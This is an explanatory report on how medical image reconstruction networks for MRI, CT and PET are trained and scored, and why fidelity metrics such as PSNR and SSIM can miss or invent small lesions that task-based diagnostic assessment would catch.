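# Image fidelity versus diagnostic accuracy as objectives for medical image reconstruction

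## What is a reconstruction network trained to do, and what is the image for?

Medical image reconstruction computes a picture of the inside of the body from the measurements a scanner collects. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records radio signals, a computed tomography (CT) scanner records how much X-ray radiation gets through the body along many lines, and a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner counts the radiation that an injected tracer gives off. In this report, reconstruction also includes denoising an existing image and super-resolution, which turns a coarse image into a finer one.

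For decades this computation followed formulas that physicists and engineers wrote by hand. Neural networks now do a growing share of it. Developers mostly train and grade these networks on image fidelity, which is how closely the output matches a better image of the same patient. But doctors use the image to decide what is wrong with the patient, and diagnostic accuracy measures how often they decide correctly.

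### Short scans and low doses

MRI is slow. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) gives scan times of 20 to 30 minutes for a standard brain protocol, 30 to 60 for a cardiac examination and 45 to 90 for a whole-body scan. The patient has to lie still throughout, which is hard for children and people in pain, and movement spoils the images. Long examinations also limit how many people one machine can scan. CT is fast but exposes patients to ionizing radiation, so the aim there is to lower the dose. In PET, the aim is to inject less tracer.

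An MRI scanner does not measure the brightness of one point after another. Each sample gives the strength of one spatial frequency, a ripple of a certain spacing and direction, across the whole region. The grid of all these samples is k-space, and it is the Fourier transform of the image $m$:

$$M(\mathbf{k}) = \int m(\mathbf{r})\, e^{-2\pi i\, \mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{r}}\, d\mathbf{r}$$

Samples near the center of k-space encode broad areas of light and dark, and samples far from it encode edges and fine detail. When the grid is full, an inverse Fourier transform produces the image.

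The simplest way to shorten the scan is to leave samples out. At an acceleration factor of 4, the scanner collects a quarter of them. If a program fills the gaps with zeros and applies the inverse transform, the result depends on which samples are missing. Samples spaced $\Delta k$ apart give a field of view $1/\Delta k$ wide, so skipping every other line halves that field, and parts of the body outside it fold back on top of the rest, which is called aliasing. Random gaps produce something more like noise. Receiver coils with different sensitivities help to separate the overlapping copies. Hospitals already use several such coils to run many scans at factors of 2 to 4, and networks are meant to make higher factors possible.

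Lowering the X-ray dose makes the data noisier. Photons arrive at random, so a detector reading with a mean of $N$ photons fluctuates by about $\sqrt{N}$. That is 0.3% of the reading at 100,000 photons, 1% at 10,000, and 1.8% at 3,000. Filtered back projection, the classical CT reconstruction method, sharpens each measured profile and then spreads it back across the image. It is quick, but it amplifies noise, and *AI for image quality and patient safety in CT and MRI* links it to poorer diagnostic accuracy at low dose. PET images are also noisy when the scanner records few counts. *The Current Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Positron Emission Tomography (PET) Imaging* describes a network that synthesizes full-dose images from scans at one-eighth of the dose.

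*Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) explains why a formula alone cannot reliably recover an image from incomplete or noisy measurements. If there are fewer measurements than unknowns, infinitely many images may fit the data. Noise is also a problem because a small error in the data can become a large error in the image. Any method therefore needs an assumption about what images look like. In older methods, researchers specify this assumption by hand, for instance that a few coefficients can describe the image well, while a network learns it from examples.

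### Training on pairs

A reconstruction network is usually trained on pairs of images, each consisting of a degraded image and a reference image of the same anatomy. The degraded image is often simulated. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) deleted k-space samples from ordinary brain MRI scans at factors of 4, 8 and 16. They also added noise to ordinary chest X-rays to simulate counts of 100,000, 10,000 and 3,000 photons. They acknowledge that such simulations may miss some of the variation in real scans.

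Training then repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The network $G$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, turns the degraded image $m_u$ into an estimate. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on the difference between that estimate and the reference $m$, and an optimizer nudges the weights so that the number falls. Over the whole training set the aim is to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell\big(G_\theta(m_u),\, m\big)\right]$$

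Many MRI networks include steps that make the estimate agree with the k-space samples the scanner collected. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network reconstructs images of new patients, for whom no reference exists.

The loss $\ell$ has to encode everything the network is supposed to achieve. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), names mean squared error and structural similarity as common choices. Researchers later use the same quantities to compare trained networks.

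For an estimate $x$ and a reference $y$ with $n$ pixels each, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

and RMSE is its square root. The peak signal-to-noise ratio puts the same number on a logarithmic scale, relative to the largest possible pixel value $L$:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}}\right)\ \text{decibels (dB)}$$

Higher is better. A gain of 10 dB means a tenfold smaller MSE, and a gain of 3 dB means about half.

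The structural similarity index compares small patches instead of single pixels. With patch means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The left-hand factors compare brightness, and the right-hand factors compare contrast and pattern together. The constants, usually $c_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $c_2=(0.03L)^2$, keep the fraction stable in dark or flat patches. Software slides a small window over the image and averages the results. Identical images score 1.

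The example below shows a four-pixel patch with one bright spot, followed by three faulty versions of it. Pixel values are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Pixel values | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50, 50, 50, 90 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Brighter all over | 60, 60, 60, 100 | 100 | 20 dB | 0.99 |
| Noisy | 60, 40, 60, 80 | 100 | 20 dB | 0.80 |
| Spot at half its contrast | 50, 50, 50, 70 | 100 | 20 dB | 0.80 |

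MSE and PSNR do not distinguish between the three faults. SSIM barely penalizes the change in brightness, which seems right, since a reader can adjust the brightness of the display. But to two decimal places, it gives the same score to a noisy patch and to a patch whose only feature has lost half its contrast, a difference that would matter to someone looking for that feature.

Squared error also favors smooth images, which developers dislike. When several sharp images are about equally plausible, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which looks smoother than any of them. Two other kinds of loss are meant to restore natural texture. A perceptual loss passes the estimate and the reference through a separate network, commonly one trained to recognize objects in photographs, and compares the internal activations. It favors estimates whose edges and textures match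 the reference's as that network represents them, and tolerates small pixel differences. An adversarial loss uses a discriminator, a network trained alongside the reconstruction network to distinguish its output from real high-quality scans. The loss is low when the discriminator classifies the output as real. Because a realistic scan of a different patient would also score well, developers usually add a pixel-by-pixel loss that ties the output to the patient's own reference.

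### What the image is for

These losses contain no term for disease. Delfino and colleagues point out that clinicians acquire an image to answer a specific question about a specific patient, and the questions fall into a few types. In detection, the clinician wants to know whether something is present, such as a metastasis in the liver. In classification, the abnormality is already known and the clinician wants to know what kind it is, such as the grade of a brain tumor. Radiotherapy planning requires an outline (segmentation). Other decisions depend on a measurement, such as tracer uptake in a PET scan, which affects how doctors stage a cancer and judge its response to treatment.

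Each type has its own scores, all of which require knowing the correct answer. In a phantom, an artificial test object, the answer is known from the design. In patients, it must come from another kind of scan or test, or from a panel of experts. That makes such studies laborious, whereas a computer can calculate PSNR for thousands of images without anyone reading them. This difference in effort probably explains much of the popularity of fidelity scores.

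The basic measures for a yes-or-no decision are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative. Raising one tends to lower the other. Suppose a reader, human or software, gives six scans a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The three patients with disease get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three without it get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. If every score above 0.5 counts as positive, sensitivity and specificity are both 2/3. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases specificity to 1 but reduces sensitivity to 1/3. At a threshold of 0.25, sensitivity is 1, but two healthy patients are called positive, so specificity is 1/3.

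The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, measures how well the reader separates the groups across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. In the example, the diseased case scores higher in seven of the nine such pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

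For outlines the usual score is the Dice score, which compares a predicted region $A$ with the true region $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

An outline of 80 pixels lying wholly inside a tumor of 100 pixels has a Dice score of (2 × 80)/(80 + 100), or 0.89. If software outlines a 100-pixel tumor perfectly but misses a separate one of 5 pixels, it still scores 0.98. That high score is reasonable if the doctor wants to measure tumor volume, but misleading if the doctor wants to count tumors. The usefulness of a task score therefore also depends on how well it matches the doctor's question.

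### How many hospitals' scanners already do this

The number of reconstruction products on the market is uncertain. Wohlrapp and colleagues cite over 80 FDA-cleared devices, a figure they take from a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, who sorted the FDA's list of AI devices by function. Carey, in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, reported the totals: 1,016 authorizations up to December 20, 2024, covering 736 distinct devices, of which 85.6% analyze data rather than generate it. The other 106 or so generate data. Some of those guide image acquisition or produce synthetic data, so a figure of just over 80 for image enhancement is plausible.

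Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, gives a newer count that divides the list differently. It covers 1,614 authorizations up to the end of June 2026, of which 399 were for imaging systems, including 103 for CT and 100 for MRI. The AI in these systems typically handles reconstruction or noise reduction, but it may instead position the patient, choose the protocol or take measurements. The 399 also include repeat clearances of updated models (without them, about 270 distinct devices remain) and leave out reconstruction software sold separately from a scanner, so the figure could be too high or too low as a count of reconstruction products. The trend is clearer, with authorizations for AI reconstruction and post-processing software growing about 25% a year since 2018, according to *sFRC for assessing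 hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026).

Device counts are also a poor measure of use. GE HealthCare told MedTech Dive that its MRI software AIR Recon DL had been used to scan more than 34 million patients by October 2024 and can cut scan times by up to half. *AI in radiology and interventions* describes deep learning as standard in MRI reconstruction.

FDA clearance does not usually establish whether these images are adequate for a particular diagnosis. Most radiological imaging devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Many have a very general stated use, such as producing images of the whole body. Delfino and colleagues explain that manufacturers support this use with laboratory tests and overall judgments of image quality. Manufacturers generally do not submit evidence on a specific clinical task, because testing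 every task would be too great a burden.

A reconstruction identical to its reference image would support every diagnosis the reference supports, so fidelity and diagnostic accuracy would not conflict. Real reconstructions contain some error, and a fidelity score measures the size of that error but reveals little about where it lies or whether the diagnosis depends on that part of the image. Delfino and colleagues warn that an image can have a low RMSE and look good but still fail to show a small lesion. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens, for which tasks, and when a better fidelity score means a better diagnosis.

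## How can an image score well and still lose the lesion?

The simplest reason an image can score well and still lose a lesion is that a fidelity metric reduces the whole image to one number, and the lesion may occupy very little of the image. Other reasons concern how a network handles ambiguous data, and these would remain even if developers scored only the region containing the lesion.

### Small lesions in large averages

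Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated how much PSNR falls when a reconstruction erases a lesion. Let the lesion fill a fraction $f$ of the volume. The overall MSE is then a weighted average of the error in the lesion and the error in the background:

$$\text{MSE} = f\,\text{MSE}_{\text{lesion}} + (1-f)\,\text{MSE}_{\text{background}}$$

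If the error in the lesion is $r$ times the error in the background, this becomes

$$\text{MSE} = \text{MSE}_{\text{background}}\,\big[1 + f(r-1)\big]$$

When the network reconstructs the lesion as well as everything else, $r$ is 1 and the bracket equals 1. PSNR depends on the logarithm of the MSE, so a larger error in the lesion changes it by

$$|\Delta\text{PSNR}| = 10\,\log_{10}\!\big(1 + f(r-1)\big)\ \text{dB}$$

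The main example is an infarct, an area of tissue that has died for lack of blood. Its volume is 100 cubic millimeters, equivalent to a sphere 5.8 mm across, and a neuroradiologist would expect to see it. In a brain of 1.4 liters, $f$ is 100/1,400,000, or about 0.00007. If $r$ is 100, meaning that the typical error in the lesion is ten times the typical error elsewhere, then $f(r-1)$ is 0.007 and PSNR falls by 0.03 dB. A network could erase the infarct, reduce the background MSE by 0.7%, and leave PSNR unchanged.

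This is a computed bound for assumed values of $f$ and $r$, not an observed failure rate. The drop in PSNR depends heavily on $r$ and also on lesion size. If the lesion is very bright and the background very clean, $r$ might be 1,000, and the drop would be 0.3 dB. With $r$ at 100, an infarct of 500 cubic millimeters lowers PSNR by about 0.15 dB, and a microhemorrhage of 5 cubic millimeters lowers it by less than 0.002 dB, which is too small to show when researchers round PSNR to two decimal places.

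Scoring slices one at a time helps only a little. On a slice through the middle of the 100-cubic-millimeter infarct, with about 17,000 square millimeters of brain in view, the formula gives a drop of 0.6 dB. Someone might notice that, but averaging over 30 slices shrinks the drop to a few hundredths of a decibel. SSIM also dilutes a lesion's effect because it averages the scores of many small windows. If 1% of the windows touch the lesion and their scores all fall from 1 to 0, the average falls by 0.01.

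People can also rate a scan well overall when it shows a small finding poorly. Mai and colleagues describe a study by Lang and colleagues in which two neuroradiologists compared a two-minute brain MRI protocol with a ten-minute one in 66 examinations. They rated overall diagnostic quality as no different, and the main diagnosis was the same on both protocols in 65 cases. In the other case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent infarct was harder to see on the fast scan. The spot was thinner than a slice, so slice position may have contributed, and the case does not isolate the effect of the reconstruction.

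### Averaging over possible patients

A lesion can also fade without vanishing, because squared error favors an average of the plausible images. Imagine 100 patients whose scans produced the same ambiguous data. In 20 of them, a certain spot contains a lesion 10 units brighter than its surroundings, and in the other 80 the spot is normal. An ordinary network gives the same output for the same data, so it has to show one brightness $a$ for all 100. The expected squared error is

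$$0.2\,(10-a)^2 + 0.8\,a^2 = (a-2)^2 + 16$$

The lowest value is 16, at $a = 2$. This brightness is the posterior mean, the average of the possible brightnesses weighted by how probable each one is given the data. No patient in the group has a lesion of brightness 2. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) makes the same point about whole images, that the average of several valid images is often not a valid image.

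| Brightness shown at the spot | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 for everyone | 16 | 3.2 |
| 10 for everyone | 80 | 8.0 |
| 10 for a random 20 patients, 0 for the rest | 32 | 3.2 |

Omitting the lesion gives an expected loss of 20, only a little more than the optimum, while showing it at full brightness gives 80. Mean absolute error (L1), another pixel loss, is lowest at the median, which here is 0. A network trained with that loss would remove the lesion completely unless its probability exceeded 50%.

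The probability of 20% depends on both the patient's data and the training set. Suppose the data are ten times as likely with a lesion as without one, and the training set contains one such lesion for every 40 normal spots. The odds of a lesion are then 10 to 40, a probability of 20%. With one lesion for every 400 normal spots, the probability falls to 2.4% and the optimal brightness to 0.24. The same data therefore produce a fainter lesion when such lesions are rarer in the training set.

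Uncertainty about position has a similar effect. If a lesion of brightness 10 is certainly present but equally likely to be at any of five spots, the output with the lowest expected squared error smears it across all five at brightness 2.

Choosing the most probable image avoids smearing but can make things disappear. Blau and Michaeli tried this on a set of handwritten digits in which one image in eleven was blank. They added noise to the images and recovered the most probable original. As the noise increased, more of the outputs were blank. Once noise hides the details, a blank is more probable than any individual digit image, because the blanks are all identical while the digits vary. Healthy tissue and lesions may differ in a similar way, since a lesion can have many shapes and positions.

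A network that fades a lesion does not necessarily destroy the information about it, because an observer who knew how the network behaved could treat a faint spot as a warning. But a radiologist may well overlook a lesion shown at a fifth of its true contrast.

### Missed and false lesions cost the same

Squaring an error removes its sign, so a missing lesion of brightness 10 and a false lesion of the same brightness each add 100 per affected pixel to the sum of squared errors. SSIM also scores the two mistakes equally, because swapping the estimate and the reference doesn't change its value.

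SSIM can depend on the sign of an error, although Mai and colleagues also argue that it never does. Their proof covers only squared error. For a reference patch with pixel values 50, 50, 50 and 70, brightening the last pixel to 90 produces the same squared error as darkening it to 50. But SSIM is 0.80 for the first change and about 0.1 for the second, so it penalizes erasing a feature much more than exaggerating it.

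Whether a missed lesion or a false one does more harm depends on what happens next. A missed infarct can deprive a patient of urgent treatment, while a false one may lead only to another scan. If the next step is surgery, the false finding could be more harmful. An ordinary fidelity loss doesn't account for these consequences.

### Realistic images of the wrong patient

Perceptual and adversarial losses make images sharper, but the details they add can be wrong. *MedGAN* (2018), which describes a network for converting one kind of medical image into another, uses a perceptual loss and notes that small structures can change the diagnosis.

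Blau and Michaeli separate two quantities. Distortion is the average difference between an output and the true image. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images, whichever patient each one belongs to. They measure it by asking how well the best possible observer could distinguish outputs from real images. In an even mix of the two, that observer is right with probability

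$$p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{TV}}$$

where the total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is 0 if the two groups have identical statistics and 1 if they do not overlap. They then consider every possible reconstruction method and ask how realistic its outputs can be for a given level of distortion. They proved that there is a boundary beyond which no method can go. On that boundary, reducing distortion further makes the images less realistic, and making them more realistic increases distortion. A method far from the boundary can still improve on both.

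The result holds for any distortion measure, including SSIM and perceptual losses, though the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture the content of an image. Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 super-resolution methods on ordinary photographs, and none combined very low distortion with very high realism.

A reconstruction method can achieve perfect realism with at most twice the lowest possible MSE, a loss of 3 dB. One way is to draw an image at random from all those that could explain the data, in proportion to their probability. The last row of the table shows the result for the 100 patients, with the error rising from 16 to 32. Every image looks real, but on average 32 are wrong about the lesion: it is missing in 16 of the 20 patients who have it and appears in 16 of the 80 who do not.

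Partial realism is cheaper. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula for the boundary, from work by Freirich and colleagues in 2021:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

Here $P$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance between outputs and real images, roughly how far pixel values must move to turn one group into the other. $D^*$ is the lowest possible MSE, and $P^*$ is the posterior mean's distance from real images. For the 100 patients, $D^*$ is 16 and $P^*$ is 4. Halving the distance to 2 therefore increases the MSE only from 16 to 20. The outputs would then show brightness 6 in a random fifth of patients and 1 in the rest, so the images would be sharper but some would show false lesions.

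Giving an adversarial loss more weight relative to the distortion loss moves a network along this boundary and makes the images more realistic but less accurate. Blau and Michaeli suggest that medical imaging may need low distortion. That would reduce convincing false details but also bring back the faint, averaged lesion. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) extends the analysis to classification. It proves that distortion, unrealistic appearance and the error rate of a classifier applied to the image cannot all be minimized at once, even with the best possible classifier for those images.

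An experiment by Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, shows how far a realism loss can depart from the patient. They trained networks to convert FLAIR brain images into T1 images, two types of MRI that show tissue with different contrast. The data were 1,700 synthetic slices, half of them with tumors. They compared three methods:

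- CycleGAN uses adversarial losses without matched pairs, plus a requirement that converting the image back should restore the original.
- A conditional adversarial network has a discriminator that sees the source image and its converted version together.
- The third network minimizes the absolute pixel error and has no adversarial loss.

The experiment trained three methods with 11 different shares of tumor images among the T1 training examples, from 0% to 100%, for 33 models in all. A separate classifier then checked 300 converted test images for tumors. With CycleGAN, more of the converted images were classified as having a tumor as the share of tumor images in training rose. The network removed tumors when all the T1 training images were healthy and added them to healthy brains when all the T1 training images had tumors.

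The classifications were steadier for the conditional network, but its pixel error changed with the training mix. The network without an adversarial loss showed the least bias, though it failed to convert tumors when it had seen none in training. But it could convert healthy brains after training only on images with tumors, probably because those images also contain healthy tissue.

Cohen and colleagues' experiment shows that an adversarial loss can change a diagnosis to match the training set, and that removing the loss does not help with a disease the network has never seen. It does not measure how often a hospital's reconstruction software adds tumors. Cohen and colleagues call their main example a caricature. The training mixes were extreme, the classifier was only 80% accurate, and a reconstruction network normally has the patient's own measurements and a matched reference to constrain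 it.

### What the scanner did not measure

Many MRI networks make their output agree with the recorded k-space samples, but this does not rule out false anatomy. A data-consistency check uses the reconstructed image to calculate what the scanner would have recorded, then compares this with what it did record. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two neighboring pixels and records 140. The pixels might be 70 and 70, or they might be 50 and 90, with a bright spot on the right. Both images give 140, so both pass the check perfectly.

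The difference between them, −20 on the left and +20 on the right, lies in the null space. For a scanner that turns an image $x$ into measurements $Hx$, the null space contains every pattern $z$ for which $Hz = 0$. In an undersampled scan with one receiver coil, it contains the ripples at the skipped spatial frequencies. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ into a measured part and a null part:

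$$\hat{x} = H^+H\hat{x} + (I - H^+H)\hat{x}$$

The pseudoinverse $H^+$ recovers what the measurements alone determine, without assumptions about anatomy. Because $HH^+H = H$, applying the scanner model to the null part gives

$$H(I - H^+H)\hat{x} = H\hat{x} - H\hat{x} = 0$$

Changes in the null part, whether correct or false, therefore don't change the result of the consistency check. Skipping more samples enlarges the null space, so the check is least informative in the fastest scans.

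Few real lesions lie entirely in the null space. A point-like lesion contributes to every spatial frequency, so even a scan that keeps a quarter of the samples records some of it. Erasing the whole lesion would change the predicted measurements, and the check could detect that change if it exceeded the noise. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result that, under a consistency requirement, a network can add a false detail only if the detail barely changes the measurements. This requirement protects large, bright lesions better than small, faint ones. Bhadra and colleagues also widen the null space to include patterns that the scanner records too weakly to recover reliably, so the argument is relevant to noisy data as well as skipped samples.

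*The troublesome kernel* (2020) explains how accuracy on one image can cause a hallucination in another ("kernel" is another word for null space). In the two-pixel example, a network might learn to turn a reading of 140 into 50 and 90, which is correct for a patient with the bright spot. The next patient's pixels are 70 and 70, which also give a reading of 140, so the network adds a false spot. If it had learned to answer 70 and 70 instead, it would erase the first patient's lesion. A network that gives one answer per reading cannot be correct for both patients, however much it is trained.

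Bhadra and colleagues looked for such errors in simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual samples. They trained a U-Net, a common image-processing network, on 2,500 adult brain images, then tested it on 69 similar images and 69 from children who had had epilepsy surgery. They compared it with two methods that need no training images. On the adult images, the U-Net produced fewer errors in the null space than the other methods and preserved fine structures that they smoothed away. On the children's images, its errors were about as large as theirs, and false structures appeared. The children's scans also came from different scanners, so anatomy may not be the only cause.

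All three methods also produced a false structure caused by errors in the simulated measurements rather than by assumptions about anatomy. An ordinary error map shows faults from both sources together. A null-space map separates them, but calculating it requires the true image, which a hospital does not have for a new patient.

### Hallucinations in recent measurements

Hakim and colleagues evaluated Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial MRI reconstruction product, and Iagaru and colleagues quote their results. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of sequences looked as good as the standard scan or better. But new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were less clearly defined. In two patients, new spots in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, though other images from the same examinations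 showed no lesions there.

Iagaru and colleagues cite this as evidence that hallucinations are common. The 84.8% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It counts all new artifacts, so it isn't a rate of false lesions, and a faster scan can produce artifacts even without a network. The two temporal-lobe cases are more worrying, because the images had less noise and looked slightly better overall than the standard ones.

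Other reports support this but give no rates. Çukur and colleagues compared MRI methods and found that a network trained on paired images suppressed artifacts best and had a lower RMSE than the classical methods, but its output contained a few subtle synthetic features. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that lesions may appear or disappear at very high acceleration.

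Some newer methods estimate the risk without needing the true image. Iagaru and colleagues calculate how much the realistic images that fit a patient's measurements can differ. If these images are nearly identical, a network that produces realistic images consistent with the measurements can hallucinate very little. If they differ widely, anyone reading the reconstruction should be cautious about its details. The researchers tested this on accelerated MRI and satellite images. The calculation depends on which images count as realistic, and these are often a finite set of examples. If a disease is missing from that set, the estimate could understate the risk.

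Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) developed a metric that estimates the level of hallucination in any reconstruction model's output, but tested it on astronomical images. Another approach generates several possible reconstructions and maps where they differ. Its main weakness, as Mai and colleagues point out, is that if a network removes a lesion from every version, the versions agree and the map shows little uncertainty.

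### What better losses and metrics can fix

Several developers have responded to the averaging problem by outlining lesions in the reference images and giving errors inside the outlines more weight in training. The 100-cubic-millimeter infarct would need a weight of about 14,000 to count as much as the rest of the brain, so in practice a lesion will probably still count for less. Reporting the error inside the outline separately is easier, and errors from the rest of the brain can't dilute it.

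A loss can also treat missed and false lesions differently. Mai and colleagues give this example:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{lesion}} \max(0,\, x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \beta \sum_{\text{background}} (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the true brightness of a pixel and $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstructed brightness. If $\alpha$ is much larger than $\beta$, the penalty for making a lesion too faint is much larger than the penalty for an equal error in the background. This corrects the equal treatment of the two errors, provided someone can decide how much worse one is than the other.

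Its effect on averaging over possible patients is less helpful. For the 100 patients with identical data, let $w = \alpha/\beta$. The brightness with the lowest expected loss is now

$$a = 10 \times \frac{0.2\,w}{0.2\,w + 0.8}$$

An equal weight gives a brightness of 2, as before. A weight of 4 gives 5, and a weight of 16 gives 8. A radiologist would be much more likely to notice the lesion at 8, but the 80 healthy patients would also have a spot that bright. Raising the weight therefore leads to fewer missed lesions but more false ones. Only more measurements or other information about the patient could separate the two groups, because their data are the same.

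Reducing or removing the adversarial loss limits the pressure on the network to match typical anatomy, and a more varied training set gives it better assumptions about what the scanner did not measure. Neither change supplies the missing measurements. Inspecting the null part of an image would at least show how much of the image came from those assumptions, but this requires the raw data and coil sensitivities, which commercial scanner software generally does not export.

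Metrics trained on radiologists' rankings can match readers' preferences better than MSE or SSIM. But the example in Mai and colleagues' review used artificially degraded images, so it may not transfer to the errors reconstruction networks make. Any metric that compares an image with a reference also depends on the reference being right. If the patient moved during the full scan, a reconstruction that removes the motion artifacts can score worse than one that reproduces them.

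Mai and colleagues found no study of lesion-weighted training that included an assessment by readers, so the method's benefit for diagnosis remains uncertain. The method also covers only the diseases that someone outlined in the training images, so extra weight on tumors does not help preserve a small aneurysm that no one marked.

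## How can an image be scored by the decision made from it?

In task-based assessment, researchers score images by how accurately a reader or program makes a diagnosis from them. The idea is older than neural-network reconstruction. The International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU) set out a framework for it in Report 54 (1996). *Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose* (Barrett, Myers and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller account and argues that an image's medical purpose is the only rigorous basis for defining its quality.

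Every such score depends on a task, a group of patients, an observer and a figure of merit. The question "How good is this CT image?" has no definite answer until all four are specified. A specific version would be "How well can radiologists tell 8-millimeter liver metastases from normal liver in adults with bowel cancer, measured by AUC?" The answer may change if the patients are heavier or the metastases smaller.

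AUC is the usual figure of merit for a yes-or-no task. It doesn't depend on how common the disease is or how much harm each kind of mistake does. Expected utility accounts for both by weighting each outcome by its probability and its value to the patient. Critics object that nobody knows the right values. Barrett and colleagues reply that researchers can choose reasonable values, vary them, and check whether the ranking of the imaging methods changes.

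### The best possible observer

The ideal observer is the decision rule that no other rule can beat. It calculates the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(\mathbf{g}) = \frac{\text{pr}(\mathbf{g}\mid H_1)}{\text{pr}(\mathbf{g}\mid H_0)}$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the image or the raw data, $H_1$ means that the lesion is present and $H_0$ that it is absent. If the data are ten times as likely with a lesion as without one, the ratio is 10. The observer answers "yes" when the ratio exceeds a threshold, which depends on prevalence and on the cost of mistakes. With one lesion for every 40 normal spots and equal costs, the threshold is 40, so a ratio of 10 means "no". If a missed lesion is ten times as costly as a false one, the threshold drops to 4 and the answer becomes "yes". At any given specificity, no observer has a higher sensitivity than this one, so none has a higher AUC.

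Calculating the ratio requires the full probability distribution of images with and without disease. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (2026) calls the ideal observer impractical for clinical images. The ideal observer is also a poor guide to whether a reconstruction helps a radiologist, because no processing can raise its score (the data processing inequality). ICRU therefore proposed applying it first to the raw data, to find out how much information the scanner has recorded. In a second stage, people would read the displayed images. Because reader studies take so much time, the first stage could also help choose which scanner settings to test in the second.

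### Observers that add up pixels

The Hotelling observer is a simpler alternative. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

$$t = \mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{g}, \qquad \mathbf{w} = \mathbf{K}^{-1}\Delta\bar{\mathbf{g}}$$

Here $\Delta\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ is the average image with the lesion minus the average image without it. The covariance matrix $\mathbf{K}$ describes how pixels vary together because of noise and differences in anatomy. These weights give the highest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of any weighted sum. The SNR is the difference between the average scores of the diseased and healthy groups, divided by the standard deviation within a group. If the data are normally distributed with the same covariance in both groups, the Hotelling observer is also the ideal observer.

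Suppose a lesion raises the brightness of one patch by 1 and leaves the neighboring patch unchanged. Each patch's brightness varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1, and the two brightnesses have a correlation of 0.6 because the patches lie in the same tissue. Using the first patch alone gives an SNR of 1. The Hotelling observer subtracts 0.6 times the neighbor's brightness from the first patch's, which cancels some of the shared variation and raises the SNR to 1.25.

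The covariance matrix $\mathbf{K}$ is difficult to work with because of its size. A heart scan with 64 projections of 128 × 128 pixels contains about a million numbers, so $\mathbf{K}$ has about a trillion entries. Barrett and colleagues describe several ways to avoid computing such matrices in full.

The channelized Hotelling observer (CHO) reduces the image to a few numbers first. Each channel is a pattern of weights that responds to one band of spatial frequencies, and sometimes to one orientation. If the columns of $\mathbf{U}$ hold these patterns, the channel outputs are $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{U}^T\mathbf{g}$, and

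$$\text{SNR}^2 = \Delta\bar{\mathbf{v}}^T\,\mathbf{K}_v^{-1}\,\Delta\bar{\mathbf{v}}$$

*Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods* (Yu, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) used five channels to reduce a 1,024-pixel region to five numbers.

The channels imitate an early stage of human vision. Experiments had shown that people process patterns through separate channels, each covering about one octave of spatial frequency. Myers added channels to the Hotelling observer because the plain version predicted human performance badly in tomographic images, where the noise is correlated. People are poor at the kind of subtraction in the two-patch example, and channels limit how much of it the model can do. Researchers often also add random internal noise, since a person may give different answers to the same image.

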